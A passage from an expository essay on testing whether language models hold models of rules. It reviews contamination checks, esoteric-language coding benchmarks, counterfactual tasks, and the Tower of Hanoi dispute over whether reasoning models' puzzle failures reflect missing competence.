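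Incomplete models are harder to identify in large language models, where researchers often have only the answers as evidence. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, descriptions of pulley systems written in a language for drawing diagrams. They asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. The possible answers ran from 1 to 5, and the language models were right 23% to 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Still, their estimates tended to rise with the true value. The estimates depended mostly on the number of pulleys and hardly at all on irrelevant details such as ceiling height. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut, since more pulleys usually mean a greater advantage.

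Two further experiments tested the limits of this ability. In the first, the models had to say which gave the greater advantage, a working system or one with the same parts in random places. They did fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect). In the second, the parts of the useless system were properly joined but passed no force to the weight. The score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represented the parts and their rough arrangement but not how force travels through the connections.

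An incomplete model of pulleys would produce these results, and a system with no such model would have done worse on the first comparison. Still, a language model might pick out the randomly placed parts just because their coordinates don't line up, without representing a pulley system. In the Communications of the ACM article, the philosopher Ben Levinstein describes language models as having partial models of some parts of the world, which work alongside shallower heuristics. The pulley results fit that description, but we can't tell from the answers alone which of them depend on the partial model and which on heuristics.

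### Competence over a family of problems

If a system can pass one version of a problem and fail another, its score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of which rules it has learned. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang and Zhai proposed that testers define a competence over a whole family of problems governed by one rule. A program generates the problems, makes them larger without changing the rule, and states each one in several ways that leave the answer the same. To count as competent, a model must answer correctly throughout the family and in every version.

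Their example is putting people in order. A problem with *n* people gives *n* − 1 comparisons in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks about the two people at the ends of the line. A second version states some of the same comparisons in reverse, as in "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but it got both versions right for only 56.8%. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left of" and "right of" lowered its accuracy across all problem sizes from 93% to 71%, although the underlying orders were the same.

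Reasoning helped a great deal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 averaged more than 99% accuracy on both versions across problems with up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version and 65% on the other. Those problems were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

Jiang and Zhai caution that a wrong answer does not show why a model failed. The model may misread the problem and build the wrong picture of who stands where, or it may read the problem correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. It may also have trouble finding the relevant sentence among a thousand others. A right answer can be ambiguous too. The person at the front of the line appears in only one comparison, so a model that finds that sentence can answer without linking any of the others. An answer to a long problem, right or wrong,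 therefore does not establish whether the model succeeded at step-by-step inference.

The condition is demanding because a single error on any problem in an unlimited family violates it. A system with a sound model of ordering that occasionally slips would fail, as would a system with no model. In practice, the condition is useful because testing it shows the pattern of a system's errors. For example, GPT-4.1's drop after a change of vocabulary is hard to explain by a missing rule of order, because the same rule governs both vocabularies. The drop suggests either inconsistency or a model of ordering that GPT-4.1 doesn't use with some wordings. To decide between the two, researchers would have to look for the order of the line inside the network, as they looked for the board in Othello.

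## How to establish that a problem was not in the training data

If a language model solves a problem that wasn't in its training data, it can't have memorized the answer, so the success is better evidence that it has a model of the rules. The argument from failure also depends on novelty, because it contrasts unfamiliar problems with familiar ones. A language model that fails on a problem from its training data may well lack a model of the rules, but unfamiliarity can't explain the failure.

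Contamination can also exaggerate the gap between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Suppose a model has an imperfect grasp of the rules and can work out 60% of the hard problems in a domain, familiar or not. If it has also memorised the answers to three-quarters of the familiar ones, it will score 90% on those and 60% on the new ones. The gap comes entirely from the memorised answers, but a tester may conclude that the model's skill doesn't carry over to new problems.

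### Training a model on known data

The surest method is to build the training data oneself. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained networks from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. Each problem named a sequence of operations, and the network had to write out the intermediate string and then the final one. The intermediate string is a small version of chain of thought, the steps that language models write before an answer.

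When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the networks got every problem right. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which was moving a letter twice. Accuracy fell to 0.01%, and it was zero when the test included an operation absent from the training data.

The zero is unsurprising, because the problem gives only a label for the operation, and neither a network nor a person could know what the label means without having seen it used. The 0.01% is more interesting, because the network had been trained to move a letter both as a first step and as a second step. It got the intermediate string right every time but almost never got the final string right. Zhao and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to the network applying the most similar pair of operations from its training, which here would be moving a letter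 and then replacing the letters.

"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down when problems differ even moderately from that data. Networks trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Some networks reached the right answer by the wrong steps, because two operations gave the same result in either order and a network trained on one order wrote out that order when the problem called for the other.

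However, every training example in the main experiment fitted two different rules. One is "carry out the two operations named". The other is the same, except that moving a letter is always followed by replacing letters, whatever the problem names. The two rules gave different answers only on the test problems. The network learned something close to the narrower rule, but after further training on data of which about 0.015% showed the missing kind of problem, it quickly learned to handle the rest.

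Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their strings. Size seems to matter little here. But they trained the larger models on the same narrow data as the small ones, whereas a commercial model's training data contain operations in a vast number of combinations, which would rule out many shortcuts. More varied data greatly helped the Othello networks, which formed a far better model of the board when trained on random games than on championship games. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that networks can learn a narrow rule when the data allow it, but much weaker evidence about what a large model has learned from varied data.

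Outsiders can't control the training data of a commercial model, but they can test the model on problems published after that data was collected. Anthropic used this method in its 2026 system card (a report published with a new model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6% on the six proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after the model's training data ended. The training data therefore couldn't have included the exact problems or their published solutions, but it may have included older problems that can be solved with the same tricks, as olympiad problems often can.

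### Counting the possibilities

Some domains are so large that no training data could cover them. On a common estimate, chess has about 10^43 possible positions. A large model's training data may contain some 30 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^13. Suppose, far too generously, that every single token completes a different chess position. The chance that a position drawn at random from all the possible ones appears in the data is then

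3 × 10^13 / 10^43 = 3 × 10^−30.

For a test of a thousand such positions, the chance that even one appears in the training data is at most 3 × 10^−27. Even if the estimate of the data's size is wrong by a factor of a million, the chance is still negligible.

The calculation holds only for positions drawn at random. The position after White moves the king's pawn two squares is one of the 10^43, but it occurs in millions of recorded games. People who choose test positions by hand tend to choose ones that others have chosen, such as famous endings and textbook traps. For hand-picked positions, a tester has to search databases of recorded games or use a model trained without particular boards.

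Even a random draw shows only that the exact item is new. There are about 10^40 ways to pick two 20-digit numbers, so a random sum of that length is almost certainly absent from the training data. But the method taught in schools breaks the sum into columns. Each column has two digits and perhaps a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, all of which occur repeatedly in ordinary text. A new sum can therefore be solved entirely with familiar steps. Chess positions can be broken down in a similar way. A queen in the corner has seven other squares along its row, each of which is empty, holds a friendly piece or holds an enemy piece. That gives 3^7 = 2,187 patterns, which determine the queen's legal moves along the row, apart from the safety of the king. The training data could include all of these patterns while containing only a tiny fraction of possible positions.

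One response is to choose the rules at random as well as the instances. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) used artificial languages, each a set of strings made from three letters and defined by a randomly chosen finite automaton with three states. One such language contains exactly the strings with an even number of *a*s. In one task, a model received a sequence of 30 letters, with a mark after each of the first 29 to show whether the string so far belonged to the language, and had to supply the last mark. In another, it received 30 strings from the language and had to complete a new one.

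Gupta and colleagues compared language models ranging from Llama 3 to GPT-5 with a simple program called an n-gram model. It takes the last few symbols, looks for the same run earlier in the sequence, and copies whatever followed it. Because it doesn't track the automaton's state, it can't solve these problems in general. The language models still did worse than this program, whether they answered immediately or reasoned first. The comparison is a good control for difficulty because a transformer can carry out the n-gram procedure.

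The number of possible languages is too small to establish that these ones are new. Gupta and colleagues note in a footnote that there are only 78,786 of these three-state automata. There are even fewer languages, because different automata can define the same one. A corpus of thirty trillion tokens could hold at least 380 million tokens on each language. Random sampling still avoids a bias towards well-known languages, which is why the researchers used it. They could use larger automata to show novelty by counting, since by a rough calculation there are about 10^27 automata with ten states.

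The task also differs from those usually cited in the argument from failure, because the model has to work out the rules from a few dozen examples in the prompt. A chess model has had the rules of chess in its training data, and the question is whether it learned them. Failure on this task shows a weakness in learning from the prompt, and a system with that weakness could still have an excellent model of the rules of chess.

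### Rare programming languages

When testers can't count how often a problem appears in the training data, they often choose problems that are likely to be rare there. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can solve 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets balance, in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing them. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Almost nobody uses these languages for real work, so AI companies have little reason to train models on them.

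Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare esoteric programming languages are by counting the projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Python had 340 to 60,000 times as many projects as each esoteric language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. None solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five chances to correct the program after seeing how it ran. Every problem they solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest quarter.

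The mistakes differed by language. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, and 35% to 60% of its failures were programs that ran normally but gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run because they broke the language's grammar.

These grammatical failures suggest that the models don't know the language. A model that couldn't reason about the problems would presumably fail in Python too, by writing valid programs that do the wrong thing, but GPT-5.4 solved them all in Python. When a program breaks the grammar, we can't test the reasoning behind it. The division between the two groups isn't clean, though. In March 2026 the benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, classed 59.2% of the failures in Shakespeare as programs that started to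 run and then went wrong. In Whitespace, the clearest case, models told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks still added visible text.

Three months later, the scores were very different in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which gave models the same problems in four of the languages but let them work as agents. An agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times, keep its work from one problem to the next and submit three answers to each. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which both studies tested.

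| Language | Tagged projects on GitHub | Best result from prompting | Result as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The early failures were not due to an inability to learn these languages. Tools alone don't guarantee success, though. The website had reported only 13.8% on Brainfuck for the best agent in March, and in the later study the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%. The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand and wrote Python programs that produced it. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems instead of 79, still far more than the five it had solved by prompting. A defender of the argument from failure could reply that an agent that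 learns by trial and error had no model of the language to begin with. If so, the low scores show only what the model knew at the outset.

The table also casts doubt on rarity as the explanation. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace or Brainfuck, yet it was the easiest of the five for GPT-5.4 to write from a prompt. Rarity also depends on how it is measured. Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python by tagged projects, but roughly 100,000 times rarer by files in a large collection of code. A rare language can still appear in the training data, and two thousand projects could teach a model a great deal about Brainfuck's eight commands.

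The same problem can also be harder in one language than in another. Adding two whole numbers takes one line of Python. Claude Opus 4.6's first attempt in Brainfuck, a hand-written program of 1,884 characters, failed, and the version that worked was 24,500 characters long. A model that made one slip in every few thousand characters would pass in Python and fail in Brainfuck, however familiar it was with both. Sharma and Chopra reply that models do well on much harder problems in mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. But a hard proof is difficult in a different way from a very long program full of fiddly bookkeeping. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that to establish the cause, someone would have to invent a small language and vary how much of it a model sees in training. Sharma and colleagues likewise decline to claim that the languages lie outside the training distribution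 in any formal sense.

### Changing a rule

A tester can also keep a familiar task and change one of its default assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used tasks such as addition in base 9 and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped. GPT-4 and other models did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones, though often better than chance. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the change.

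Changing the base of an addition problem exposes reliance on memory, because the remembered answer is now wrong. In base 10, 27 + 15 is 42. In base 9, a column carries at nine, so 7 + 5 gives 3 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 43. A model that answers 42 has probably defaulted to base 10, so this error is more informative than an arbitrary wrong answer.

But base 9 changes the rule as well as the instance, so the first premise of the argument from failure no longer holds. A pocket calculator that adds correctly in base 10 would fail every one of these problems, yet nobody would infer that it lacks the rules of ordinary addition. To keep the argument, a critic has to say that the real rule covers any base and that a system which understands carrying could adapt. Failure would then be evidence against a model of that general rule, but it wouldn't show whether the system has a model of base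 10 addition.

The chess task stays closer to the original rules because it changes only the starting position. That makes it a fairer test but a less novel one. The swapped arrangement is one of the 960 starting positions of Fischer random chess, a popular variant, so games that begin from it may be in the training data. Surface changes have a related weakness, since a model may recognise a well-known puzzle even when all its parts have been renamed.

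### Looking for traces of memory

Testers sometimes use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it learns from, so a detector can compare the probability of a passage with that of similar passages that can't have been in the data. Testers can also supply the first half of a test question and check whether the model reproduces the second half. If it does, the question was almost certainly in the training data, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models learn from many texts that they can't reproduce.

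Detectors that use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data are unreliable. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such detectors barely beat guessing in most settings. Large models train on most of their data only a few times, and so much text repeats other text that it is hard to separate what a model has seen from what it hasn't. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the problems a model has seen and 50% of those it hasn't, and that half the problems in a test were in the training data. A problem that the detector doesn't flag still has a 44% chance of having been there, so the result is almost no help in showing that a problem the model failed was new.

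Developers can search the training data. Anthropic did so for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the questions there with their answers. It then rewrote 100 of them so that the answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. The new versions may have been slightly easier, but the result suggests that a problem can be in the data without helping a model much. For MMMU-Pro, another set of image questions, Anthropic found many of the images in its data and couldn't easily write equivalent questions, so it didn't report a score.

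Another way to estimate how much a model has memorised is to remove the legitimate means of answering. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web. Without web access or time to reason, Claude Mythos Preview got 24.0% right. In some answers, it wrote at length and worked towards a solution from general knowledge. Only 15.1% of its short answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this figure the better upper limit on what the model had memorised.

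The most contested case concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in public software projects, where the official fixes are also public. OpenAI stopped testing its models on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version, after finding signs that models had memorised some of the fixes. Anthropic kept the benchmark and tried to filter out memorised problems. A Claude model compared each attempted fix with the official one and estimated the probability that the model under test had copied it from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments and disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If it flagged any attempt at a problem, Anthropic removed that problem for every model.

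Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%. At Anthropic's reference cutoff, the filter for possibly memorized problems removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three versions of the benchmark, and the newer model's lead shrank by no more than 3.5 points. It also led at every other cutoff. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that its detectors are imperfect.

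The effect of the auditor's errors depends on which memorised problems it misses. If it catches half of them, and the others are similar, removing them all would cut the 13-point lead by roughly 7 points. Under the same assumption, the auditor would have to miss nearly three-quarters of them for the lead to disappear. But the missed problems may be different. A model might remember which file contains the bug and what the fix has to achieve, then write its own code. Such a fix would look like an independent solution at almost any cutoff, so trying many cutoffs does little to detect this kind of memory. The better evidence is that the newer model also improved on Anthropic's private tests, which were never in any training data.

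Both sides in this disagreement want to know whether a model's successes are genuine. The argument from failure also requires that the problems the model failed were new to it. An auditor that looks for copied answers can't establish this, because a wrong answer seldom resembles the official one, whether or not the model has seen the problem.

### Similar in what respect

Suppose a tester has settled that an item is new. Whether it is also out-of-distribution is a separate question, and Zhao and colleagues offer a formal way to put it. They treat the training data and the test as two probability distributions over problems. The distance between them, known as total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of problems. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If *B* is the largest possible error on a single problem,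 they prove that, with high probability,

average test error ≤ average training error + 2*B* × distance + an allowance for limited data.

The theorem sets only an upper limit. A system with a perfect model of the rules would make no errors at any distance and still satisfy it. Since the average error can never exceed *B*, the limit adds no information once the distance reaches one half.

The formula also requires a distance that can't be measured directly from the data. In a domain as large as chess, two collections of positions from the same source will share few positions beyond the opening, so comparing exact positions would make the collections look very different. The tester has to group the problems by some feature and compare the groups, and the distance depends on the feature chosen. Suppose a model has seen only sums of numbers with up to five digits and is tested on sums of 20-digit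 numbers. If the tester groups the sums by length, the old and new sums have nothing in common, and the distance is 1. If the tester instead groups the columns by their two digits and incoming carry, the old and new sums contain the same 200 cases in similar proportions, and the distance is close to 0.

Which problems count as similar depends on how the system represents them. For a system trained on shorter sums, a 20-digit sum is familiar if the system adds column by column, but new if it treats each number as a whole. So a tester can't fully establish that a problem is outside the distribution for a given system without knowing something about how the system represents problems, which is what the argument from failure is supposed to reveal. It would also be circular to call a problem unfamiliar because the model failed on it, and then explain the failure by the unfamiliarity. Testers can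 avoid this by choosing a measure of similarity before the test, such as the number of digits or the number of pieces on unusual squares, and then measuring how accuracy changes with it. If accuracy falls with length but not with the number of carries, for example, that is some evidence of which features the system relies on, even if the testers never find out exactly what was in its training data.

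## When a system that knows the rules still fails: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models stop solving simple puzzles once the puzzles grow large enough. Critics replied the same month that flaws in the tests caused the failures. This is the best-known dispute over whether models fail for reasons other than not knowing the rules.

### Competence and performance

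The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s to explain why people make mistakes in languages they know. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident, and almost anyone gets lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another. Limits of attention and memory explain these failures. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

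In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applied the distinction to machines and described how psychologists tell the two kinds of failure apart. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists measured where infants looked instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle changed the result for the infants but not for Nim, so his failure was much better evidence of missing competence than other chimpanzees' failure to talk.

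Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They do not mention knowledge in this definition. An auxiliary factor is anything else that lowers performance, and they list three kinds that affect language models.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a tester can check whether a model is sensitive to English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Asking the question also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar, which a system could be bad at even if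 it follows the grammar well.

A computational bottleneck limits how much processing a model can do before it answers. One experimental model can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the tester chooses. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

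Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it had formed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with it. The network did well on new problems only after further training removed the memorised answers.

Someone could use the phrase "ideal conditions" to excuse any failure, since no test is ideal. Grzankowski and colleagues limit this excuse by saying that we may still attribute a capacity to a system that has failed if another cause explains the failure better than the absence of the capacity does. This requires a positive reason to attribute the capacity, and a rival cause that accounts for the details, such as which problems the system fails and where in its answer it goes wrong. The Apple results include both kinds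 of detail.

### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles whose rules fit in a prompt and stay the same as the puzzle grows. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another, never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on the third peg. Before moving the largest of *N* disks, the player must move the other *N* − 1 out of the way, and afterwards must move them all again to put them on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves.

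| Puzzle | Task at size *N* | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg | 2^*N* − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding or jumping forward | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for *N* = 3 |
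| Blocks World | Restack *N* blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to *N* |

The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, along with versions of the same systems that answer without long reasoning. They also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. An attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

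On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around 8.

Two further findings drew the most attention. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of reasoning, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although most used far fewer than the 64,000 tokens allowed. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. When they included a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same sizes. Following a procedure should be easier than finding one, so they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

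The second finding is less surprising than it sounds. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is a standard textbook example, so the models probably already knew it. For Checker Jumping, the supplied "algorithm" tries every possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't identify the right move, so a model following it still has to search. A system that knew the rules of both puzzles would gain little from either algorithm. But the result does rule out one explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures, that the models couldn't think of a method.

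### Impossible crossings and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the first published reply, credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point is that some of the river crossings have no solution. The first version of the Apple study used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. According to *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018), the boat must hold at least two people for up to three pairs, three for four or five pairs, and four for six or more. Every instance with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the study scored each one as a failure by the model.

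Shojaee and colleagues removed these instances in their revised version of November 2025, explaining that a larger boat would change the structure of the puzzle. They also noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved. The correction therefore removes some meaningless zeros from the graph but doesn't change the point at which the models collapse.

Lawsen's second point is that the answers for larger puzzles are too long for the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit, at about 41,000 tokens. The 8,191 moves for 13 disks don't, and 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12. But 8 disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there, as Lawsen accepts. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen had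 put the largest possible size at 7 or 8 disks, mistakenly assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step.

The revised reply instead attributes the failures to models cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked four models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures.

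This success is weak evidence that the models have a model of the rules, because a system could reproduce such a program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make the same objection when they explain why they didn't allow tools. But the program does show that the method was available to models that failed to carry it out by hand. Cutting answers short doesn't fully explain the failures either. Stopping a list early doesn't make the moves already listed illegal, and the Apple simulator found wrong moves well before the end.

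### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable system will rarely complete a long task without a mistake. Suppose a system knows the rules and the method, and gets each move right with independent probability *p*. Its chance of solving a puzzle with *N* disks flawlessly is *p*^(2^*N* − 1), because the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
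|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically nil | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically nil | practically nil | 4% |

If a system gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with 8 disks to under 2% with 12. A sudden collapse is therefore not evidence that the system lacks the rules. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again reported abrupt collapses. They had predicted that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so they took the abruptness as evidence of brittle heuristics. Yet they give the same formula for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

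But a constant, independent chance of error on each move doesn't fit the Apple results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on 5 disks suggest that it gets about 99.9% of moves right. At that rate it should have solved 8 disks about three times in four, but it almost never did. The errors also came too early. With a constant accuracy of 99.9%, the first wrong move in a failed attempt would come at about move 120 on average with 8 disks, and at about move 425 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues report first errors at around move 40 to 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50.

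So the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. This could happen if a system loses track of the disks more easily when there are more of them, or if it stops working through a long solution and writes down a list of moves with little checking. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles models tend to go straight to the final list, which would also explain the shorter chains of reasoning. If so, the fall in effort caused part of the collapse, and the experiment measured how the models handle a tedious task as well as what they can do.

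Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of the slip explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched off. It collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with randomness it had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but slips are still possible because the most probable token can also be wrong, and without randomness the model repeats that mistake on every run.

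### What the sceptics can still say

Marcus admits that the Apple argument has a weakness but finds it powerful overall. He calls it embarrassing that language models can't reliably solve a puzzle that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved in 1957 and whose solutions are all over the web. He thinks a general reasoner should be able to carry out a simple, known algorithm every time. That is a reasonable demand of a machine that people will rely on. But it is a strict standard, the one that the board inside a chess program meets, and a system that falls short of it over a thousand steps may still have a model of the rules.

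A more direct test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the failures remain. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time. A program showed the models the new position after each move, so they didn't have to remember where the disks were. Their performance still collapsed, and with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The models often returned to earlier positions and repeated the moves they had made there.

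This counts against the idea that losing track of the disks was the only problem. It is weak evidence on whether the models knew the rules, because the program blocked illegal moves, and a player who knows every rule can still keep returning to the same positions without a plan. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once. They gave the step-by-step version only to models without extended reasoning, so their results don't show what a reasoning model would have done.

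The model's failure on the three-pair river crossing is harder for a defender to explain away. The shortest solution has 11 crossings, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by about the fourth, though it managed a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger crossings. That is an odd explanation here, because three pairs and a two-seat boat is the classic form of the puzzle. It appeared in a collection from about the year 800, with married couples in place of actors and agents. Lawsen remarks that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, since each move follows mechanically from the last. That difference explains why a model might fail to find a crossing plan, but not why it would propose an illegal one. Either the model misunderstood the rule about agents, which is awkwardly worded, or it didn't apply the rule consistently.

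The "Alice in Wonderland" problems are shorter still. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers varied only the numbers, keeping them at 7 or less, so the problem's length and difficulty stayed the same. They contrast this design with the Apple study, where larger puzzles also required longer answers.

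Most of the models without extended reasoning were right less than 40% of the time. The best of them, GPT-4o, averaged 59%. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was nearly perfect on one pair of numbers and scored near zero on another, over 60 attempts at each. Asking the models to think carefully before answering didn't eliminate such large differences.

Nezhurina and colleagues then asked the models three easier questions about the same family to rule out trivial causes. The first asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, which requires understanding the family but no arithmetic. The second asked how many siblings Alice has, which requires addition. The third asked how many girls there are in total, which requires counting Alice as a girl and has the same answer as the original problem. Models that had scored near zero on the original did well on all three, and their accuracy varied much less with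 the numbers used. The models could evidently read the text, add the numbers and keep track of who was a girl.

Some reasoning models showed the same weakness. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its accuracy still changed greatly with the numbers in the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged over 70% and varied much less, though Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that similar problems were in their training data.

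These failures are much better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi results, because length, notation and arithmetic can't explain them. But they mostly show inconsistency. A model that could not infer that Alice is her brother's sister should fail whatever the numbers are, yet the stronger models succeeded almost every time with some sets of numbers, and their correct answers came with correct reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues themselves describe the ability as present but fragile. They used only four to six sets of numbers for each problem, so it is hard to tell which property of the numbers made the difference.

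### Facts that a model has stored and cannot recall

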